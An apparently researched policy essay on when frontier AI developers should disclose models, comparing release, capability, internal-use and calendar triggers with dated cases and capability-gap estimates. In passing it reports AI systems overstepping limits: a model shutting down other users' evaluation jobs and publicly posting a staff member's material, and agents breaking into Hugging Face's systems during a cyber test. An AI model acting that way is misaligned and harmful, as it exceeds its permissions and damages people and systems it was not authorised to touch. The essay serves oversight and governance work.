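# When Frontier AI Developers Must Disclose: At Public Release or When Internal Models Reach New Capabilities

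## What is disclosed about a frontier model, and what starts the clock

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. These companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before customers can buy them, and some models never go on sale. So much of the time, a developer probably has a model more capable than any on the market. The usual deadline for telling outsiders about a model is the day of its release, because that is when developers publish their test results. Researchers and legislators have proposed other deadlines, and the choice determines how long outsiders go without knowing what such a model can do.

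On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about models that neither company had released. While testing them, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said only that they made the discoveries in "recent months" and withheld the exact timeline, so the public cannot tell how long it went without knowing that AI models could find such weaknesses.

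### The stages of a model's life

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that before training starts, a developer already has the expected start and end dates, the planned amount of computation, the location of the data centres and some forecast of how capable the model will be. The forecast relies on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. The forecast can be wrong, so Belfield also wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises during training.

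Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots, and often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Before training ends, a developer has scores for the snapshots and a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, records that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to add a safety review before letting staff use the model widely.

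A developer can also know less about this stage than one would expect. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company widened the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

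Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Much of it checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for action. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

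Even when a definition seems this clear, establishing that a model has met it can take weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It did not state that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on one test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination, in which test material leaks into a model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tried the model against a hardened browser and operating system. A duty that begins when a model "reaches" a threshold could begin on either date, 25 days apart, unless the rule specifies which.

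Internal use begins when the developer's own staff or systems use the model for real work, whether or not outsiders also have it. Writers disagree about whether to count models that outsiders have. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work counted only models available exclusively inside the company. They reject this definition because it leaves out models that do safety-critical work in-house while also being on sale. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) likewise include internal versions of released models if those versions have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition seems better for questions of timing, since internal use continues after release.

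A developer may know little about a model on the first day of internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review, in which a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel while the model was kept out of the company's coding tools. The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model was asked to end a single evaluation job and shut down every other user's similar jobs. In another, it publicly posted a staff member's internal material against that person's wishes. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it began using these versions. It also concedes that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviours, so a report written on 24 February would have missed them. These behaviours were rare and tended to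 occur in long working sessions, which are hard to reproduce in a one-day test.

Some models then enter a limited-access stage, when the developer lets only selected partners use them. Mythos Preview reached this stage on 7 April, when Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. At this stage, outsiders can report what they find, and the developer sees how the model works on systems unlike its own.

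Public release means making a model available to customers or the general public. The developer usually publishes a system card with it, a document describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and covers weapons-related abilities, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, how far the model speeds up Anthropic's own research, and misbehaviour the company caught while monitoring internal use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable 5.1 is sold to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users and has fewer, so the same model is in public release and limited access at once.

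A developer can also publish a model's card without releasing the model to the public. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on the day limited access began, and had already decided not to sell that model generally. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass riskier requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

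Developers keep learning about a model after they release it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later. In the change log, OpenAI says it clarified how its tests of the model's behaviour worked and expanded on their limits. Developers also keep training and modifying models, and nobody has settled when an update amounts to a new model.

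Some models are never publicly released. Fortune (2026) reported that a second OpenAI model, which the company had neither released nor publicly named, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since deactivated it, so a disclosure duty that begins at public release would never apply to that model.

### Why the months before release matter

Testing a product before sale makes sense when the danger falls on the buyer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples, but argues that merely possessing powerful AI can endanger other people. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, or the model can pursue aims that nobody gave it while it works inside the company. METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest,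 and disclose them even in unreleased models. It does not ask developers to disclose everything at once, and accepts that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

AI research automation, the use of AI models to build better AI models, makes the timing of disclosure matter more. A model in internal use can write training code, generate training data and help to grade the next model, all before outsiders know that it exists. Some of this already happens. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of using Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, and a fourfold average gain in productivity among Anthropic staff who worked with Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden fault, or one that someone has tampered with, could corrupt the data or code behind its successor, and that the damage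 could compound over generations and might be hard to detect. They also expect companies to hesitate to sell a model that greatly speeds up research, since competitors would benefit too. The models that outsiders most need to know about would then be released later, or not at all. How far the industry has automated its research is a matter of judgement. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automated research, which it describes as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

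### What, to whom and when

Arguments about disclosure often fail to separate what a developer must reveal, who must receive it, and when. System cards make these questions easy to confuse because developers use them to disclose test results and safeguards to everyone on launch day. A company that objects to publishing details of an unreleased model may be objecting to its competitors reading them, in which case a confidential report to a regulator on the same date would meet the objection.

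Charnock and colleagues sort the content of disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their questions can be as specific as how many hours a model works without human steering, or what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The detail and timing of a disclosure can also depend on the audience. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, while giving its home government the exact level and the steps behind it. To protect research plans, Charnock and colleagues would let a developer tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to its commercial models, then tell the public after a short delay. In the cryptography case, the government got its answer well before the public did, and neither date depended on a model release.

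Timing is the subject of the sections that follow. It turns on the trigger, the event that starts a duty to disclose, and there are four main candidates:

- Under a release trigger, the duty starts when the developer makes the model available to customers or the general public.
- Under a capability trigger, it starts when a model reaches a defined threshold, even if the company has no plan to sell it.
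- An internal-use trigger starts the duty when the developer's own staff or systems begin real work with the model.
- With a calendar trigger, the developer owes a periodic report on fixed dates, covering whatever models exist then.

Proposals and company policies often combine disclosure triggers. Delaney and colleagues want a full update within 14 days when a new internal model seriously undermines the developer's most recent argument that its internal use of models is safe, with quarterly reports as a backstop. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and, separately, regular Risk Reports covering all its models. Laws combine triggers in other ways.

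### Model M

A hypothetical model, M, makes the triggers easier to compare. It is stronger than any model on the market when its developer starts using it, and it reaches each stage on a round date.

| Date | What happens | Who outside the company has the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Internal use begins | Nobody |
| 1 February | M crosses a capability threshold | Nobody |
| 1 April | Limited access begins | Selected partners |
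| 1 July | Public release | Customers and the general public |

M crosses its threshold a month after staff begin to use it. This order is realistic because training can continue during internal use, and better tools can make a model more capable. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, it paused the parts of its internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security rules, so that work was already under way. For simplicity, M's developer recognises the crossing on the day it happens, though a real developer might need weeks.

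The time gap is the period between a model's first internal use and its public release. For M, it is six months, or 181 days in a non-leap year. The capability gap is how much more capable the best internal model is than the best public model on the same date. M's four dates are not enough to determine the capability gap, because it also depends on which other models are public.

The disclosure delay is the time between a model's first internal use, or the day it reaches a capability, and the developer's disclosure of that fact. If M's developer announced on 1 March both that it was using M and that M had crossed the threshold, the delay would be two months for the first fact and one month for the second. Later sections give the date on which each rule would require the developer to disclose M.

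## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) warned that AI companies were increasingly keeping their most capable systems in-house, and that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink the insiders' advantage in the near term. Both could be right if developers release each model sooner, which shrinks the time gap, while faster progress widens the capability gap.

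### From months to points

The speed of progress connects the two gaps. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves at a steady rate, and the developer releases every model after the same time gap. Its best public model today is then whatever it had internally one time gap ago, and its internal models have kept improving since. So:

capability gap = rate of progress × time gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best public score has risen by 14 points a year. If Model M's developer always waits six months before releasing a model, and its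 models improve at that pace, the capability gap between its internal and public models is 14 × 6/12 = 7 points.

Epoch's list of record scores gives a rough idea of how much time a lead in points represents. The best public score rose from 147.5 on 10 June 2025 to 155.1 on 11 December and 162.5 on 9 June 2026, or about 7.5 points every six months. A developer whose model was seven points ahead of the best public one in June 2025 would have had roughly what customers could buy that December. The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 record holder, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, almost as wide as the seven-point lead in the example.

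The average gap between two groups of models is a poor guide to how fast the leading group improves, so 14 points a year is a better estimate than a rate based on the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. That works out to 2 points a month, which would put Model M's developer 12 points ahead. But Epoch also compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and that implies only about 1 point a month.

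The relation assumes that the developer eventually releases every model. A model that is never released has only a capability gap, not a time gap, and that gap closes when any public model matches its capabilities.

The size of the gap also depends on whose public models are counted. A developer's new internal model is usually more capable than its own public models, but it may not be more capable than a competitor's. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models speed up engineering work more than OpenAI's best internal ones do.

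A single score also averages over many skills, so a model that leads by only two points overall could still be the first to cross a threshold in cybersecurity. Several of the known internal models drew attention for one skill, mathematics.

### The known cases

Very few models have public dates for both their internal development and their release. Buck and Anders give two older examples, both from OpenAI. One is GPT-4, which the company finished pretraining about seven months before releasing it. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Further training then turns the result into a usable assistant, so the finished GPT-4 existed for less than seven months before its release.

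Their second example is o1, the first reasoning model, which they say OpenAI kept secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, by which time "Q*" existed, to September 2024. This measures the age of the project, and the o1 that customers received may have been a much newer model than anything OpenAI had in November 2023.

For the later cases, we have a date by which the internal model existed but no date for its public release. In August 2025 Delaney and Acharya described an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. They wrote that the public would not get it for months, even though OpenAI had just launched GPT-5. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model in October 2026. According to Free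 Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, that model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts show what the model could do by early October, but OpenAI may have been using it for much longer.

Anthropic has also disclosed internal models. On 14 August 2026 it published a Risk Report describing an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and notes that it is for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions, including Model 2, that it never intends to release. The newer Model 4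 became public knowledge in November, when METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The dates for both models in the table come from 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese press account of that assessment.

| Model | Start of the count | What the start date measures | Public release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | End of pretraining | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
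| o1 | November 2023 or earlier | Earliest known sign of the project | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview and o1-mini | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Summer 2025 | First known result | Still months away on 28 August 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | October 2026 | First published results | None when the papers appeared | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | End of training | None planned | No end |
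| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | End of training | None by 5 November 2026 | Unknown |

The time gap starts on the first day of internal use, and none of these start dates is that day. Pretraining ends before a model is ready for most work, so counting from there probably overstates the gap. Published results come after internal use has begun, so counting from them understates it. Even the dates for Anthropic's models are ambiguous. 新智元 presents them as the months in which training finished, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which may be some weeks after training finished.

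The table cannot show whether the time gap is growing, because only the two oldest gaps have measured lengths. Averaging those two would leave out the open-ended cases, which are the models that might have stayed internal longest.

### Reasons to release sooner, and to wait

Buck and Anders think that OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months because it had so few serious rivals, and that it probably could not do so now. They think developers now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. Buck's median guess is that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar figures. His guess covers everything insiders know that bears on safety, so it is not an estimate of the time gap between internal and public models. Buck and Anders think it matters more to know how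 companies train models to be safe than to learn about new capabilities early.

Epoch's release data allow a rough check on whether the lead has shrunk. When a new model raises the best public score by several points, its developer must have been at least that far ahead the day before. On 12 September 2024 o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points, from 130.0 to 136.6, and in December the full o1 raised it by another 6.0, to 142.7. Eleven more releases set records from January 2025 to June 2026, and none raised the score by more than 3.2 points.

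This fits the view that competition has shortened the wait, but it is weak evidence. The jump in capability on release day shows only the minimum by which internal models were ahead, because a developer can release its second-best model and keep the best, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Frequent releases don't prove short waits either, since a developer can release models often and still hold each one for a long time first.

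Delaney and Acharya base their argument on companies' reluctance to sell competitors a model that speeds up AI research. They cite an assistant called "Gemini for Google", which Google trained on proprietary data and offers only to its own engineers. But a company might keep such a tool private simply to protect the data, which weakens the example.

Computing costs could also lead developers to keep their best models internal. Chips that serve customers are not available for research, so a developer short of chips may earn more in the long run by using its best model to develop the next one. This matters most for very large models, which cost the most to run.

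Security worries give developers another reason to delay release, because skills that could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons appear first in internal models. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. A long gap can therefore be deliberate, and even useful if somebody outside the company knows about it.

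Their evidence that the gap is already growing is weak. The Olympiad model shows that a substantial gap existed in August 2025, but they offer no earlier measurement for comparison.

The two sides partly agree, because Buck and Anders also expect the trend to reverse if one company uses its own models to pull clearly ahead. Such a company could keep its best model for research and lose few customers. The two sides disagree mostly about whether rivals will stay close. In the summer of 2026, the top public models were nearly tied. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, and these differences were far smaller than the uncertainty in any one score. If Anthropic or OpenAI had held back a good model that summer, it would have risked losing customers to the other. Readers cannot tell from public scores whether one of them had already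 pulled ahead internally.

### How the capability gap can grow while the wait stays the same

Most of the argument about incentives concerns the time gap, but the capability gap also depends on the rate of progress. Faster progress widens the capability gap even if every developer keeps to its old release schedule.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that scores on the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At 8 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay corresponds to a gap of 4.7 points. At today's 14 points a year, a four-month delay produces the same gap. So a developer could have cut its delay by nearly half since GPT-4 and still have internal models as far ahead of its public ones.

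Now suppose Model M's developer keeps its six-month wait, but on 1 January its internal progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year.

| Date | Pace of internal progress | Pace visible in public releases | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 14 points a year | 14 points a year | 7 points |
| 1 April | 28 points a year | 14 points a year | 10.5 points |
| 30 June | 28 points a year | 14 points a year | 14 points |
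| After 1 July | 28 points a year | 28 points a year | 14 points |

On 1 April the gap is 10.5 points, with 3.5 from three months of progress at the old pace and 7 from three months at the new pace. By the end of June it reaches 14 points, double its size before the speed-up. Outsiders who track only public models see nothing unusual until July, because every model released before then dates from before the speed-up. By the time public releases accelerate, the gap has stopped growing. To keep it at 7 points, the developer would have had to halve its wait before release to three months.

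Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period.

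That number depends heavily on how one analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Purely as an illustration, applying that range to Model M's 7 points gives a gap of 8 to 20 points, or about 10 when other companies' models are included. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

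Whether the acceleration is visible depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that this reading fails once internal models are included. He also puts the pace METR found several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the leading developer withholds its strongest model and uses it for research. Outsiders may therefore be missing both the time gap, because they lack the start dates needed to calculate it, and the rate of progress, because they estimate it from models that are already old.

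### Two comparisons of internal and public models

METR's November assessment contains a rare direct measurement of the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's unreleased Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, according to 新智元, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1. If a point on AECI is roughly equivalent to a point on Epoch's index, Model 4's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 represents three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, or less than two months at double that pace. Both are well short of the six months in the Model M example. METR took the scores from Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself, and the comparison covers only Anthropic's models.

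Scores also don't measure advantages that come from how a company uses its models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, and so get more out of the same model. The October mathematics results suggest a gain in ability as well, since OpenAI said that most of them took, on average, only as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

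METR had access to more companies' internal models earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable ones between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May. METR tested those models and public ones, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

Those two months greatly affect any comparison with public models. When the assessment began, the best public score on Epoch's index was 156.2, from GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March, while METR's assessment was still under way, and GPT-5.5 Pro had raised it to 161.7 by 19 May.

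If METR had tested an internal model with a score of 161 in late February, that model would have been almost five points ahead of anything on the market, or about four months of progress at Epoch's rate. It would have had no lead over the models publicly documented by 19 May. Both comparisons would be accurate, but the first shows what the public was missing while company staff were using the model, and the second shows what was still secret when the report came out.

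Counting all "publicly documented" models narrows the gap further, because the category includes models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which had a published system card although almost nobody outside its developer could use it. A measure of the gap should therefore state the date of the comparison and whether it counts all publicly documented models or only those the public can use.

### A selective record

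Nearly all of these cases became public because a company chose to reveal them. OpenAI published the mathematics papers, and Anthropic described Model 2 in its Risk Report. METR saw Model 4's scores because Anthropic gave it the data, and Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published about them.

Security incidents occasionally reveal internal models. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March that descriptions of Mythos had been found in an unsecured data store, and Anthropic confirmed the model's existence only after that leak. By then the company had been using Mythos Preview for a month. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed an OpenAI model that the company had never named.

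The models that companies voluntarily disclose are an unrepresentative sample. Companies like to announce striking results, which may be why two of OpenAI's known internal models are known for their work in mathematics. They mostly don't mention exploratory models that did nothing remarkable. 新智元 reports that METR's list of unreleased Anthropic models goes back to one from 2022. Anthropic also appears often in the record because it publishes regular reports and gave METR access, so it may look more secretive than competitors that disclose less.

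The record supports only modest conclusions. Internal models have been several index points ahead of public ones on at least some dates, and developers never meant to sell some of those internal models. The delay before public release shows no clear upward trend, and the longest measured delays are from 2022 to 2024. If METR is right about the pace of progress, the capability gap at Anthropic has probably grown, unless the company has also roughly halved the time it keeps models to itself. There is too little public evidence to draw even that conclusion about Google DeepMind and Meta, whose internal models could be slightly or far ahead of their public ones.

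## Disclosure at public release

The large developers already work roughly as a release trigger would require, so there is a record of how often they comply.

### How the rule works

A company's tests of a new model help it decide whether to launch, and it publishes the results in a system card on launch day. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model. It used an earlier snapshot for slower work, such as trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous biology, then compared automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model. Staff experts wrote up their findings, took comments from colleagues and passed the results to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. A developer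 therefore probably knows much of what is in a card well before launch day.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) states the rule most clearly. It would require large developers to publish a system card "at the time of deployment of a new model", or when they add "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The card would summarise the tests, the results and the safeguards. Developers would also publish their safety policy and certify that they follow it. Anthropic's post introducing the proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), gives about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, as examples of where the size cutoff might fall.

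Companies could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as they noted and justified each omission. An attorney general could seek penalties for serious violations, but the company would first have 30 days to fix them. The proposal does not specify when this grace period begins. If it begins at launch, a developer could publish its card a month late without penalty, and if it begins when the attorney general complains, the developer could take even longer.

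The proposal also leaves "deployment" undefined, and Anthropic sometimes uses the word for internal use. The Mythos Preview card places the 24-hour review before "deploying an early version of the model for widespread internal use". Read literally, the proposal could therefore require disclosure when staff begin working with a model. Anthropic almost certainly meant release, since it presented the rule as a way to write existing industry practice into law. California's later statute avoids this ambiguity by requiring a transparency report for each released model, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

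### Why a launch is a convenient deadline

A launch is public, so anyone can notice that a card is missing. A regulator can do so without inspectors or access to the company's computers. If a developer failed to report on an internal model, outsiders would probably learn of the failure only from someone inside the company.

The rule also requires little that is new. Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had safety policies like its own, and argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, expects developers to be more reluctant to skip tests if they have to admit it publicly.

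Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure at public release than before it. Once a model is on sale, competitors can pay to use it and measure its abilities, so published test scores reveal little that they couldn't find out themselves. The objection is stronger for information in a model card that customers cannot learn from using the model, such as how the developer trained it or how much it speeds up the developer's own research.

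Waiting also gives the developer more to report, such as the behaviours that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed.

Outsiders can easily check that a system card exists, but it is much harder to tell whether it is complete. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises a card that Anthropic published. According to the analysis, Anthropic had stopped giving certain details about contaminated training data and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

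### How punctual companies have been

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known example of a late card. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new public models. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025. On 3 April, Google said it had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken its promise. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

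Whether Google broke its 2023 commitment depends on how one reads it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that some people think it requires a report, but not necessarily on launch day. Anthropic's proposal would have settled when the report was due, though Google's 22-day delay would still have fallen within the 30 days the proposal allows for correcting a violation.

The card came three weeks after the model became available to the public, and it was also short. Fortune quoted a governance expert who called it "meager", and a Google spokesperson who said that a fuller safety report would come only once per model family. In the card, Google promised to publish the next detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available.

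OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a card. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

The 2026 record looks better, although it covers only a handful of launches. In February, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published that model's card with the release, and the dispute was about whether the company's own policy required stronger safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, but the card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Pro version probably runs the same underlying model several times and combines or selects the answers, and OpenAI had argued that tests of the ordinary version were a good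 proxy for an earlier Pro version. But GPT-5.4 Pro set a new public record on Epoch's index the day it was released, so the most capable system on the market by that measure had no safety results of its own.

Google published its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship that autumn, on time, counting from the wide release on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the company's cards, gives that date for Argon's. The list shows only the latest date for each card, so a date after launch would not prove that a card was late, but a card dated launch day must have existed by then. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Argon's safeguards in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, also on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, is more than 90 pages long.

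| Model | First outside users | Public release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental" | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | February 2026 | With the release |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | Covers GPT-5.4 Thinking only |
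| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Never | 7 April 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | None listed as of 5 November 2026 |

The "first outside users" column excludes people who had access only to test the model. In 2025, the problems were late and missing cards. In the unclear cases from 2026, the questions are which version of a model a card covers and whether selected partners count as the public.

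### Greenblatt's criticisms

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued against tying transparency duties to releases, and would prefer quarterly reports or a grace period after launch. His first criticism is that a document that can delay a launch will be rushed. Companies are already hurrying to launch models, launches are complicated, and managers will press staff to finish the document on time even if quality suffers. Safety researchers will then spend their time inefficiently, on whatever they can finish in a few weeks.

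Some evidence of this haste comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected figures on how long outside testers had. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These testers were doing different jobs, so the figures do not show that testing time is shrinking, but none of the testers had long. Anthropic admits in the Mythos Preview card that late in its evaluation it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

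Anthropic has also corrected its disclosures after publication. With the Mythos Preview card, it published a separate report on the model's alignment risks, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days later, it amended the report to clarify that testers had attacked one key part of its monitoring system rather than the whole. Anthropic's (2026) June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a change in how one test was graded, but the company later clarified that the published scores did not include that change. These corrections are limited evidence of carelessness, since a company that logs its corrections publicly will look more careless than one that edits quietly.

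The best reply to Greenblatt is that the rule works because developers are in a hurry. A company that badly wants to launch will finish the model card if it cannot launch without one. Google could launch Gemini 2.5 Pro without finishing the card, and it took three more weeks and still produced a thin one, so extra time alone does not guarantee better work. A developer could also start the card earlier, since it already tests snapshots during training. I expect a release deadline to produce more documents and a later deadline to produce better ones, but there is too little evidence to show how large either effect is.

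Greenblatt's second criticism is that release rules draw attention away from models in internal use, which he thinks probably pose most of the risk. If all the safety work leads up to the launch, people in the company may come to see the launch as the dangerous moment and assume that everything before it is safe.

A wide launch creates its own dangers because it gives the model to many people whom the developer cannot vet. A release card can also cover risks from internal use. Anthropic described incidents from internal use in the Mythos Preview card. In its Argon report, Google assessed how far AI was speeding up its own research and concluded that there was no significant acceleration overall, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. But a release card discloses internal risks late, and outsiders who learn in July about an accident in February cannot help to prevent it.

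Greenblatt's third criticism is that a rule triggered by public release doesn't cover models that a company never releases. A duty to report on those models would fit awkwardly into a launch process. He thinks this matters most if internal models are far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

By that standard, nondisclosure does little harm for now, because the lead of Anthropic's unreleased Model 4 was only a few months of progress. But the public knows about that lead only because Anthropic let METR look at its records. Under a release rule alone, a company could get a year ahead internally without having to disclose it, so nobody outside could tell when the exception had become important.

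### Could the rule keep models inside?

People who responded to Greenblatt also worried that requiring risk assessments for a launch but not for internal use would make it relatively more attractive to keep a model in-house. In the worst case, a developer would use its best model to build the next one and tell nobody about either.

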